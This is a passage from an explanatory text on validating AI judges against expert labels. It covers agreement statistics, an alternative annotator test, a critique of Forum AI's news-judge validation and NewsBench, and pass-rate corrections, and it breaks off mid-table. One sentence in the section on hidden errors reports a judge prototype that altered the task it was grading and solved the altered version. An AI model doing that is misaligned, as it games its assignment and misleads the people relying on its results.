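The judge's score also depends on whose labels it has to match. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, cites a study of medical summaries in which the judge's agreement was 0.83 with at least one expert but only 0.51 with the majority. In the 13 studies whose agreement rates the review compares, the median is 0.83 and the lowest is 0.66, so this judge looks typical by the first measure but would come last by the second.

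Agreement with at least one expert isn't useful evidence of fidelity, because every disagreement between experts gives the judge another label that counts as correct. If there are only two labels, the judge can't fail on a case that splits the experts. In the earlier example, where three experts and a judge are each wrong on 15% of cases, the judge agrees with the majority on 80.7% of cases but with at least one expert on 90.5%. A judge that tossed a coin would agree with at least one expert on 69%. Matching at least one also gets easier with every expert the team adds.

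A single expert's labels cost less but include that person's habits. A majority vote, or an average for numerical scores, removes many individual mistakes. However, the judge's agreement with either one isn't comparable to the experts' agreement with one another.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied how AI models reply to people who describe their troubles online. They scored each reply on how far it soothes the person, reframes the situation, or endorses the person's account of what happened and who was to blame. Two clinically trained annotators rated 60 replies, and the researchers compared two AI judges with the annotators' average ratings. The last column estimates what a third, equally consistent expert would score against the same average. All other figures are quadratic weighted kappas.

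| What the reply does | Expert with expert | Qwen judge with average | Claude judge with average | Expected from a third expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothes | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Reframes | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Endorses | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

The last column uses the earlier formula for numerical scores, with kappa as the measure of reliability. For endorsement, the average of two experts has a reliability of 2 × 0.40 / 1.40 = 0.57, so a third expert's agreement with that average should be about √(0.40 × 0.57) = 0.48.

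On reframing, the Qwen judge seems to have matched the experts, scoring 0.71 against their 0.69, but it fell short of the 0.75 that a third expert would probably reach. On endorsement, both judges seem to have done better than a third expert would. Chi and colleagues rightly warn against concluding that the judges outperformed the annotators. With only 60 replies, the 95% interval for the experts' own kappa on endorsement runs from 0.04 to 0.64. If the true value were 0.64, a third expert would reach about 0.71 and beat both judges. The researchers also used the Qwen judge's scores to select replies with both high and low endorsement, and a wide range of scores tends to raise weighted kappa.

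The same study shows why the reference should come from experts. Groups of about three laypeople also rated the replies, and their majority vote detected only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked. If the laypeople's votes were the reference, a judge that found all 30 would be counted as wrong on 12 of them.

Adjudicated labels are usually the best reference for a rubric that is meant to have one right answer, but researchers rarely measure how reliable these labels are. They could have a second adjudicator settle the same disputes without seeing the first one's decisions. If 20% of cases go to adjudication and two adjudicators would agree on three-quarters of those, 5% of the final labels depend on who adjudicated. Two judges that score 93% and 96% might rank in the opposite order under a different adjudicator.

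It also helps to report the judge's agreement with the experts separately for cases on which the experts agreed from the start and cases that someone had to adjudicate, because errors on disputed cases are easier to excuse. Fan and colleagues found the largest gaps between AI and human scores on answers where the humans disagreed more.

### Fixed cut-offs and permitted drops

The simplest pass criterion is a fixed cut-off, such as a kappa of 0.70 between the judge and the experts. A team can set it in advance and anyone can check it, but it doesn't account for noise in the experts' scores. If one expert's scores have a reliability of 0.40, even a perfect judge will correlate with that expert at only about 0.63, so the judge would fail.

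*A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) combines a fixed cut-off with a comparison to human markers. It requires the quadratic weighted kappa between essay-scoring software and a human marker to be at least 0.70, and no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human markers. A third rule limits the difference between the average human and automated scores to 0.15 standard deviations, which catches software that ranks essays well but gives them all marks that are too high.

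The two agreement rules can lead to different decisions. In *FinResearchBench II*, the benchmark for financial research reports, judge-human and human-human agreement both had mean kappas between 0.62 and 0.70. The judge therefore stays within the permitted drop but falls below the fixed cut-off.

In *GDPval*, the test of professional work, Patwardhan and colleagues report that their automated grader agreed with experts on 66% of comparisons, while experts agreed with one another on 71%. If we ignore ties and assume each side wins half the time, these figures correspond to kappas of 0.32 and 0.42. A difference of only five percentage points in raw agreement thus becomes a drop of 0.10 in kappa, the most that Williamson and colleagues allow. Both kappas are also far below 0.70.

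The formula used earlier for two graders also converts these figures to error rates. If errors are independent, the experts are each wrong on about 18% of comparisons and the grader on about 25%, so the grader makes over 40% more mistakes. The grader also doesn't provide results for all 220 public tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues had good reason to keep human comparison as their main method.

### The alternative annotator test

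Calderon and colleagues propose a test that asks directly whether the judge could replace one of the experts. It needs at least three experts who have labelled the same answers, and the researchers suggest that 50 to 100 answers are usually enough. It works as follows:

1. Set one expert aside. For each answer, measure how close that expert's label is to the labels of the remaining experts, and how close the judge's label is to them.
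2. Count the share of answers on which the judge is at least as close as the expert, and the share on which the expert is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Use a t-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the expert's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper and faster the judge is.
4. Repeat this with each expert set aside in turn, and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
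5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of experts the judge has beaten. The judge passes if it is at least 0.5.

Fan and colleagues applied the test to their law exams. Their judge combines GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 and uses the lowest of their three scores. The experts had marked the 50 answers from 0 to 10, and two experts' marks for the same answer differed by almost two points on average. The researchers set ε to 0, so the judge's low cost did not count in its favor.

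With the first expert set aside, the judge's mark was closer to the average of the other two experts' marks on 36 answers, and the first expert's mark was closer on 14. That is 72% against 28%, a difference of 44 percentage points with a standard error of about 13. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a t-value of about 3.4.

| Expert set aside | Judge closer | Expert closer | Corrected p-value |
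|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 36 | 14 | 0.002 |
| Expert 2 | 34 | 16 | 0.009 |
| Expert 3 | 37 | 13 | 0.001 |

All three p-values are below 0.05, so the winning rate is 1.00 and the judge passes. This is good evidence that the judge's marks lie closer to the experts' shared view than one expert's marks usually do. But the test counts only which mark is closer, so being closer by half a point counts as much as being closer by five, and the test doesn't show whether the judge's remaining errors are serious.

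The allowance, ε, needs more caution. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts are the most expensive. With ε at 0.2 and enough answers, a judge can pass when the expert is closer on almost 60% of them. The price of experts is a reason to want a judge, but it isn't evidence that the judge is accurate, and evaluations often use experts because mistakes in that field have serious consequences. The researchers accept any value that a team can justify, and they include the consequences of mistakes among the considerations. Fan and colleagues' choice of 0 is safer for a benchmark that others will rely on.

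Skewed labels are a problem here too. In one collection of news summaries, the experts' majority score for factual consistency was 5 out of 5 on 89% of summaries. Mistral-v3, a small model that also gave mostly 5s, passed the test on this criterion, while stronger models that gave a 5 only about 30% of the time did much worse. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could pass by always answering "5", since it would at least tie with the expert on most summaries. They correct for this by weighting each answer in inverse proportion to how common its majority label is, so that rare labels count as much in total as common ones.

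### Why inconsistent experts make relative tests easier

Any criterion that compares the judge with the experts becomes easier to meet as the experts become less consistent. For example, with a permitted drop of 0.10 in kappa, the judge must reach 0.70 if the experts agree with one another at 0.80, but only 0.30 if they agree at 0.40.

The alternative annotator test has the same property in a less obvious form. A judge could give every answer the average mark without reading any of them. When the team sets one expert aside, that expert's mark differs from the other two because all three make random errors. The constant judge makes no random error, but it misses all the real differences between answers. If the experts' random errors are large enough, they matter more than the differences the judge misses. For normally distributed scores, we can calculate how often the constant judge comes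 closer than the set-aside expert to the average of the other two.

| Reliability of one expert's scores | Answers on which the constant judge is closer |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 24% |
| 0.7 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 58% |

With ε at 0 and enough answers, this useless judge passes when the experts' reliability is below 0.5. With ε at 0.2, the judge needs to be closer on only 40% of answers, so it passes when reliability is below about 0.7.

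The law experts' average weighted kappa was 0.49. At about that level of agreement, a judge that gave every answer the same score would win half the time. Fan and colleagues' judge won 68–74% of the time, so it must have been responding to the quality of the answers. A team with less decisive results would need another measure, such as the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts', to rule out a judge that merely avoids extreme marks. A judge that always gives the same score would show no correlation with the experts.

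Calderon and colleagues write that a judge is less likely to pass when experts disagree a lot, but also that weak annotators make the test easier to pass. Their simulations show how both can be true. If the experts get worse and the judge stays the same, the judge passes more easily. If both get worse together, the judge's advantage is no larger and the comparison is noisier, so the team needs more answers to detect the same difference. They advise reporting how well the experts agree and using an ε of at most 0.1 when agreement is low.

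*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor by some of the same researchers, drops the requirement that the same experts label every answer. The test draws three human labels for each answer, replaces one at random with the judge's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this on many random samples of the answers. The judge passes if replacing a human raises disagreement by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error.

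This margin also grows as the experts become less consistent. If alpha between the experts is 0.90, disagreement is 0.10 and the judge may lower alpha by 0.01. If alpha is 0.20, the judge may lower it by 0.08.

If a judge labels at random, replacing one of three human labels with the judge's leaves only one of the three pairs with any real agreement, so alpha falls by about two-thirds. The judge would pass only if this drop is smaller than the permitted margin, which requires the humans' alpha to be below about 0.13. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, random judges never passed when alpha was above 0.1, and the researchers advise against using the test if alpha is below 0.2. That minimum rules out random judges, but it is a very low standard for experts whose labels will serve as the gold set.

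Above that level the test seems to work well. Omar and colleagues tried 18 AI models on 20 datasets, and 71 of the 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. One image dataset came with independent correct labels, so they could check the test's decisions. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least as accurate as the human annotators, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. They found that about 100 answers were often sufficient for the test.

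The test measures whether the judge follows the view most annotators share. When the researchers simulated a large and a small group of annotators with different standards, a judge that followed the large group usually passed. If a panel includes two schools of professional thought, the team should run the test within each school, which requires at least three labels per answer from each school.

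A relative criterion is therefore useful only after the experts have been shown to be consistent enough. The team should set a minimum for expert consistency in advance and, once the experts meet it, require the judge to do about as well as another expert would. If the experts miss that minimum, passing the relative criterion shows only that the judge is no worse than a poor measurement.

### Errors that an average conceals

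A judge can pass all these tests and still make errors that matter, if they fall on a small or unusual part of the cases. For example, judges are known to favour models from their own family. Li and colleagues explain that a judge and the model it grades may have been trained on similar data and have the same gaps in knowledge. The judge then misses the model's mistakes because it would have made them too.

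Suppose a test set contains 500 answers, 100 of them written by models from the judge's own family. If the judge agrees with the experts on 80% of those 100 answers and 92% of the rest, its overall agreement is 89.6%, which looks good. To find the problem, the team has to compare agreement across the models that wrote the answers and check whether the extra errors favour the judge's own family.

Fan and colleagues tried to limit this bias by using the lowest of three models' scores. This prevents one lenient model from raising a grade but lets one harsh model lower it. If each model wrongly marks down 10% of good answers, independently of the others, at least one will do so on 27% of them. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the lowest score still matched the experts better than single models did, perhaps because the models were too lenient to begin with. GPT-4o was the most lenient of the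 four judges they compared, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were stricter.

An average can also hide the direction of the errors. Two judges may each be wrong on 10% of medical answers, but if one errs by rejecting safe advice and the other by approving dangerous advice, only the first is fit to screen answers before patients see them. Li and colleagues consider missed failures especially important because an unsafe answer that passes may never reach a human reviewer.

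Some weaknesses appear only on cases that a random sample rarely contains. In one study from the review, Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, and its agreement with human annotators fell from a kappa of 0.78 to 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts. In another, judges performed worse in Kinyarwanda than in English. Other judges rewarded fluent writing despite factual errors, and one prototype changed the matching task it was supposed to grade and then solved the changed version.

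A team can look for such weaknesses with small sets of prepared answers. It might insert one factual error into a good answer, translate an answer, or pad it without adding content, and see whether the judge's label changes when it should. These answers need expert labels too, because an edit can change more than the team intended. Their results belong in a separate table, because including them in the main results would make the overall figure depend on how many difficult cases the team added.

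## A published validation of a news judge, step by step

In October 2026, Goldfarb and colleagues published a validation of a judge that grades AI news reporting. The judge belongs to Forum AI, which evaluates AI systems for a monthly fee, according to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025). Robbie Goldfarb co-founded the company with Campbell Brown, a former head of news at Meta. The company was therefore testing its own product, but the paper gives enough figures for an outsider to check most of its conclusions.

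### From interviews to a tuned judge

Forum AI first interviewed senior people from journalism, intelligence, foreign policy and other fields about how they assess answers to political questions. The company turned the interviews into written criteria, then watched the experts apply them to real chatbot answers, as *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes. It revised the criteria until the results matched what the experts would have concluded on their own.

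For source quality, graders label each citation by type (primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal) and by whether the outlet is state-controlled. The experts designed a formula that combines these labels into a score from 0 to 100 for the whole answer.

Neutrality required a flowchart because what counts as neutral depends on the question. If a user asks for the case in favour of a policy, a one-sided answer counts as neutral but a refusal doesn't. If the question contains a false premise, the answer must correct it without overcorrecting. If the user asks what a government should do, the answer must present the competing positions without steering the user towards one. Answers that fail then get a political label of left, right, or no clear lean. Wilde and colleagues publish some of these rules but keep the full flowcharts proprietary, so outsiders can't have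 their own experts apply them.

Two specialists then labelled the same cases separately, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The specialists who labelled the citations hadn't helped to write the standards. One set of cases, used for tuning the judge, had about 230 citations, 100 answers for neutrality and 60 for political lean. (Wilde and colleagues instead give about 300 for neutrality and 200 for political lean.) The developers planned to stop tuning when agreement no longer improved or when the judge was about as reliable as the experts.

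### The results of the two tests

Goldfarb and colleagues set a target for each test. The experts had to reach an alpha of at least 0.67, and the judge an F1 above 0.70 against the adjudicated labels. These are the results on the held-out cases:

| Criterion | Cases | Experts' alpha (95% interval) | Judge's F1, weighted | Judge's F1, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source type (six labels) | 146 | 0.83 (0.76 to 0.89) | 0.81 | 0.75 |
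| State-controlled outlet (yes or no) | 147 | 0.69 (0.52 to 0.83) | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Neutrality (yes or no) | 159 | 0.72 (0.60 to 0.83) | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Political lean (three labels) | 99 | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.78) | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The paper's abstract gives only weighted F1 values, in which common labels count for more. The unweighted values are lower, most noticeably for source type and political lean, but they also exceed 0.70.

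The F1 target is easy to meet when one label is rare. The published precision and recall imply that about 25 of the 147 citations were to state-controlled outlets, and that the judge found about 21 of these and flagged nothing else. A judge that flagged nothing would have had a weighted F1 of 0.75 and passed. The real judge did much better, but it still missed about one in six citations to state-controlled outlets. With so few cases, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 35%.

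The evidence for expert consistency is weaker. Only source type has an interval entirely above the 0.67 target. The estimates for state control and neutrality meet the target, but their intervals extend below it. For state control, alpha was also much lower on the held-out citations than on the tuning cases, where it was 0.93. The drop may be due to chance, since the test set contained few state-controlled outlets, or the new outlets may have been harder to classify.

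The specialists' agreement on political lean was 0.65, which missed the target. Under the method, senior experts should then have revised the standards before anyone tested the judge. Goldfarb and colleagues tested it anyway, called the agreement promising and said they were still improving the protocol. They argue that having three labels makes agreement harder, but alpha already corrects for chance agreement, and the specialists reached 0.83 on source type with six labels. A better defence is that 0.65 is hardly distinguishable from the 0.69 for state control, which passed. The samples are too small to show whether either criterion meets the target.

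### Does the judge match the experts?

Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that their judges reproduce expert consensus "at levels comparable to inter-expert agreement". Their results don't show this directly, because they report alpha for the experts (0.72) but only F1 for the judge (0.86), and these scores can't be compared with each other.

However, we can estimate how often the judge and the specialists each departed from the gold labels. Weighted recall equals the share of answers the judge labelled correctly. For neutrality it is 0.86, so the judge departed from the gold label on 14% of answers.

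The specialists' figure comes from alpha. The published results imply that roughly 60 of the 159 answers had the rarer neutrality label, so two labels drawn at random would differ about 47% of the time. An alpha of 0.72 means the specialists disagreed 28% as often as random labels would, or on about 13% of answers. If the senior expert sided with one specialist in each disagreement, the average specialist differed from the gold label on half of those answers, or about 7% of the total.

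| Criterion | Average specialist departs from gold label | Judge departs from gold label |
|---|---|---|
| Source type | at most 7% | 21% |
| State-controlled outlet | about 4% | 3% |
| Neutrality | about 7% | 14% |
| Political lean | at most 12% | 22% |

The paper doesn't report how common each label was for source type and political lean, so the figures for both are upper limits. They were calculated as if all labels were equally common, which makes chance disagreement as large as possible.

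This comparison slightly favours the specialists, since their own labels became the gold labels wherever they agreed. If errors are independent, a new specialist would disagree with the gold label on about 8% of the neutrality cases, still well below the judge's 14%. The samples are small, but the judge seems to match a specialist only on state control. On the other three criteria it probably makes more mistakes than a specialist does, even though it passed the F1 target on all of them.

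### Scores for whole answers

The judge agreed with the experts much less on sourcing scores for whole answers than on those for single sources. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' was 0.76 for single sources but only 0.37 for whole answers, with an interval of 0.26 to 0.48. The judge's score for a whole answer differed from the experts' by an average of 12.8 points on the 100-point scale.

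One possible reason is that an answer's score averages over its citations. If most answers cite a similar mix of sources, their true scores will be close together, and small errors will change their order. The judge may also repeat a mistake within an answer, such as misclassifying an outlet that the answer cites several times. Goldfarb and colleagues don't report how well two experts agree on whole answers, so it isn't clear how much of the shortfall comes from the judge's errors.

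A correlation of 0.37 is too low for any single answer's score to be reliable. A chatbot's average over thousands of answers can still be useful, provided the errors don't raise some chatbots' scores more than others'.

### The comparison with unguided coding agents

Goldfarb and colleagues also asked whether a capable AI model could have built an equally good judge without experts. They gave two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, a minimal description of the task with example questions, answers and citations. Each agent wrote its own rubric, tried it out and revised it once. Neither received the expert standards or any expert labels.

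| Agreement with experts | Expert-guided judge | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking single sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Detecting bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Ranking whole answers (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Average error on whole answers (points out of 100) | 12.8 | 27.6 | 28.9 |

The expert-guided judge did best on every measure, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that encoding expert reasoning is the critical step and that prompt engineering can't replace it.

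The experiment doesn't support such a specific conclusion, because the expert-guided judge had both the written standards and many rounds of tuning on expert labels, while the agents had neither. An agent that read the standards might have done as well, or one with only the labels might have inferred the experts' preferences. To separate these effects, the researchers would need to build four judges with the same AI model: one with the standards, one with the labels, one with both and one with neither. They plan experiments that isolate the contribution of expert input.

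Some of the gap also comes from definitions. The experts counted a source as bad if it was commercial, informal, state-controlled or writing outside its main area of competence. An agent that rated an investment bank as a good source on interest rates would lose points under a rule it had not been given. The agents also scored sources from 1 to 5, and these scores were converted to a 100-point scale. An agent whose converted scores were all 25 points too high would have an average error of 25 points even if it ranked every answer correctly.

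The two agents also differed, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.27 on single sources. The paper gives one result for each, so another attempt by the same agent might have gone quite differently. The comparison does show that an AI model given only a short task description is unlikely to guess these experts' standards. That is a good reason to write the standards down, but the comparison doesn't show how much the tuning added.

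### The authors' own limitations and plans

Goldfarb and colleagues plan to recruit more experts and check whether the consensus depends on who is on the panel. This would fill the largest gap in the validation.

They also want to mark ambiguous cases as ambiguous, instead of assigning each a single label, and test whether AI models recognize them. Extending the method to healthcare, defence or finance would require new experts and new standards, since only the general procedure carries over.

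The paper leaves out factual accuracy because that judge was at an earlier stage of validation. Wilde and colleagues report the judge's results in the companion paper on NewsBench, the benchmark Forum AI built these judges for.

### How Forum AI uses the judges in NewsBench

Wilde and colleagues put 3,135 questions to four chatbots and had the judges grade about 12,500 answers. About 500 of the benchmark's questions change each month to keep up with the news. These results are for the models available on 10 May 2026:

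| Chatbot | Neutral answers | Answers with no false claim | Average source score | Lean of non-neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 78.8 | 4.9 left for each right |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 81.5 | 12.7 left for each right |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 74.8% | 91.1% | 74.3 | 15.5 left for each right |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 73.7 | 4.2 right for each left |

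The validation supports some of these comparisons better than others. Gemini and Claude differ by less than a point on neutrality, too little to tell them apart even with a perfect judge. The 13-point gap between Gemini and Grok is more credible, because random grading errors tend to shrink such gaps.

The lean ratios are sensitive to small labelling errors. If all of a chatbot's non-neutral answers leaned left and the judge mislabelled 5% of them as leaning right, the reported ratio would be only 19 to 1. The overall direction is probably right, but the difference between 12.7 for Claude and 15.5 for ChatGPT could easily come from a few mislabelled answers.

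The factual results are the least reliable. When specialists labelled claims as true or false, the interval for their alpha was 0.26 to 0.51, entirely below the target that Goldfarb and colleagues set. Wilde and colleagues had senior experts settle the disagreements and still used the judge. The judge's weighted F1 was 0.75, but its unweighted F1 was 0.69, just below the target.

The judge's errors on the test set are also hard to reconcile with its results in the full run. Its published recall implies that it rejected about a quarter of the test claims that experts accepted. At that rate, it would have marked at least a fifth of all claims in the full run as false, but it marked fewer than 5%. The test claims were probably much harder than ordinary ones, so the test doesn't show how often the judge wrongly rejects an ordinary claim.

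Even a small error rate in the judge would matter, because a single rejected claim fails the whole answer. Claude's answers contained 17 claims on average. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, about 16% of completely accurate answers of that length would fail. Chatbots that make more claims per answer also have more chances to fail, whether the errors are their own or the judge's.

Wilde and colleagues defend the judge with a review of over 200 claims that it had marked false and the specialists had marked true. Senior fact-checkers found that in 60% of these cases the judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. In one case, a chatbot had written that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. Counting that 60% in the judge's favour, Wilde and colleagues estimate that about 85% of its "false" labels were correct or defensible. But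 the written standard counts ambiguous claims as true, so labelling one "false" is still a mistake.

Another concern is that the factual judge may favour a model from its own family. It runs on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 also powers the version of ChatGPT that came first on factual accuracy by almost 16 points. ChatGPT may really be the most accurate of the four chatbots, but Wilde and colleagues don't report the judge's accuracy separately for each one.

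Forum AI's publicity piece, *Introducing NewsBench*, claims more than the papers do. It calls the chatbots' answers "expert-judged", although AI judges graded them. It also reports that the judges reached 86% agreement with expert consensus, without naming a criterion. That figure matches the neutrality judge's in the October papers, but the factual judge agreed with experts on only 74% of its test claims.

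The most widely reported result was that 90% of answers about elections had a material flaw. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error, so at least 54% must have failed on bias or sources without containing one. Across all topics, however, fewer than a quarter of answers failed on neutrality and about 15% cited a state-controlled outlet. Either the election answers were far worse than the rest, or the 90% includes other weaknesses in sourcing, such as citing commercial websites. Neither paper reports comparing the material-flaw verdict, which combines these criteria, with experts' own verdicts on whole answers.

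Forum AI argues in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* that AI companies shouldn't be the final judges of their own products, because the company that built a system would also decide how to test it, which thresholds to accept and which results to disclose. The same objection applies to Forum AI, which validated its own judge. Forum AI also has commercial ties to the industry it grades. Axios reports that its investors include the venture fund of Perplexity, which competes with the four chatbots. Anthropic responded to the NewsBench results by asking to review the underlying data. If Forum AI released the held-out cases with each specialist's original labels and the judge's decisions, outsiders could recalculate the results of both tests and check whether the judge makes more mistakes on some chatbots than on others.

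## Using a validated judge on large numbers of answers

A judge that has passed both tests will still mislabel some answers. These errors, like those of human graders, bias the measured pass rate unless the wrong passes and wrong fails happen to balance. Labeling more answers doesn't remove the bias, but a team can correct for it if it knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake.

### Correcting a pass rate

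Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. (They are the judge's recall for "pass" and for "fail".)

Suppose sensitivity is 0.9, specificity is 0.8, and 70% of a model's answers are good. The judge passes nine-tenths of the good answers, which is 63% of the total. It also passes a fifth of the bad ones, which adds another 6%, so the observed pass rate is 69%. In general,

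observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and therefore

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the formula gives (0.69 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.49 / 0.70 = 70%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, which miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones.

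The observed rate was only one point off here because the two kinds of mistake almost balanced. They don't balance for most other models, even with the same judge:

| True pass rate | Pass rate the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 20% | 34% |
| 40% | 48% |
| 70% | 69% |
| 95% | 86.5% |

The judge makes weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse. It still puts them in the right order, as long as its sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model.

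The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies errors in the observed rate, so if J is 0.1, an error of one percentage point becomes an error of ten in the corrected rate. The correction can't remove the experts' mistakes, because it estimates the pass rate that the experts would have recorded.

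### How precise the corrected rate is

A team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of expert labels, so both are uncertain. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that takes this into account. Apart from some small-sample adjustments, it uses the following variance for the corrected rate:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

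Here p is the observed pass rate on n judged answers and θ is the corrected rate. Specificity, q₀, comes from m₀ answers that experts labelled bad, and sensitivity, q₁, comes from m₁ answers they labelled good.

Suppose the judge in the example grades 10,000 answers, and experts label another 200 chosen at random, of which 140 are good and 60 are bad. The 95% interval is about ±6.7 percentage points. If the team counted only the uncertainty from the 10,000 judged answers, it would report ±1.3 points, which is far too narrow. Having the judge grade a million answers would narrow the interval only to ±6.6 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 expert labels.

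In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones, Lee and colleagues' interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An ordinary interval around the judge's raw pass rate almost never did, except at the few true rates where the judge's mistakes cancel out.

Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 expert labels produce an interval less than ten points wide. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and it passes 30% of answers. But these figures give a corrected pass rate of exactly zero, and because a pass rate can't be negative, about half the interval is cut off. If the same judge passed 70% of answers, the formula would require about 540 labels for an interval that narrow.

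A team can get more from its labels by dividing them unevenly between good and bad answers. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each to see which kind of mistake is more common, then labeling more of whichever kind of answer adds more uncertainty. The team shouldn't use the judge's labels to find the bad answers, because if it looked only among answers the judge had failed, every bad answer it found would count as a success for the judge, and specificity would appear to be perfect.

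In the example, the judge does not help. Averaging the experts' 200 labels and ignoring the judge gives a margin of ±6.4 points, slightly better than the ±6.7 with the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for their correction to do better than expert labels alone. Even at 0.90, the correction helps only if the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%.

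None of the seven judges tested on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

### Combining many judge labels with a few expert ones

Prediction-powered inference usually gets more out of the same labels. The judge grades everything, experts grade a random sample, and the team uses the sample to measure how far the judge's pass rate is from the experts':

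estimate = judge's pass rate on the other answers + (experts' pass rate − judge's pass rate on the sample).

Suppose the judge passes 69% of the 10,000 answers. On the random sample of 200, experts pass 72% and the judge passes 71%. The judge's rate was one point too low on the sample, so we add one point to 69% and estimate that experts would pass 70% of the 10,000.

We can also start from the experts' 72%. The judge passed 71% of the sample but only 69% of the other answers, which suggests that the sample has slightly better answers than the rest. We therefore lower the experts' figure by two points, to 70%.

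A tuned version applies only a fraction of this adjustment, set to give the narrowest interval. That fraction is about two-thirds for this judge, which gives 70.7%. It is zero for a judge that guesses, which leaves the experts' average unchanged.

| Method, with 200 expert labels and 10,000 judge labels | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Experts' average alone | ±6.4 points |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | ±6.7 points |
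| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.1 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±4.6 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as the correction formula, and the tuned version is at least as precise as the plain one. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using a random 10% of the votes as the expert labels. The tuned method's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, about a third as wide as the correction formula's.

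However, 10% of the votes was only 41 to 49 votes for each pair of models. By the standard formula, averaging those votes alone would give an interval of about 23 to 26 points, so the judges added nothing useful. On the comparison between Claude and Qwen3, J was only 0.14 for both judges, so they were not much better than guessing.

Prediction-powered inference also requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of the answers being graded, which teams can easily overlook. Suppose a team instead uses its gold set, after adding failures until they make up half of it. The judge in the example would pass 55% of the gold set, and the experts would pass 50%. The method would subtract the five-point difference from the observed 69% and give an estimate of 64%, although the true rate is 70%.

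The correction formula would still give 70%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many answers are bad. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. But it works only if the added failures are as easy for the judge to detect as ordinary ones. Failures taken from user complaints may be harder or easier to detect. A fresh random sample avoids this problem and lets the team use the more precise method.

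### When the judge makes different mistakes on different models

The correction can rank two models in the wrong order if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose 70% of model A's answers are good and 60% of model B's are. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 on both models' answers, but its specificity is 0.8 on A's and only 0.6 on B's, because B writes its bad answers in a confident style that the judge tends to pass.

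| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 70% | 60% |
| Judge's specificity | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Pass rate the judge reports | 69% | 70% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 70% | 71.4% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 70% | 60% |

The judge scores B one point higher than A. If the team measured specificity only on A's answers and used it for both models, the correction would widen B's false lead to 1.4 points. Labelling more of A's answers would make this wrong result look more certain without correcting it.

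Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger reversal in real data. Two AI models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Gemma did better by 4.8 percentage points. Fiedler then had judges decide whether each answer was correct and tried several ways of estimating the difference from their labels. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge:

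| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
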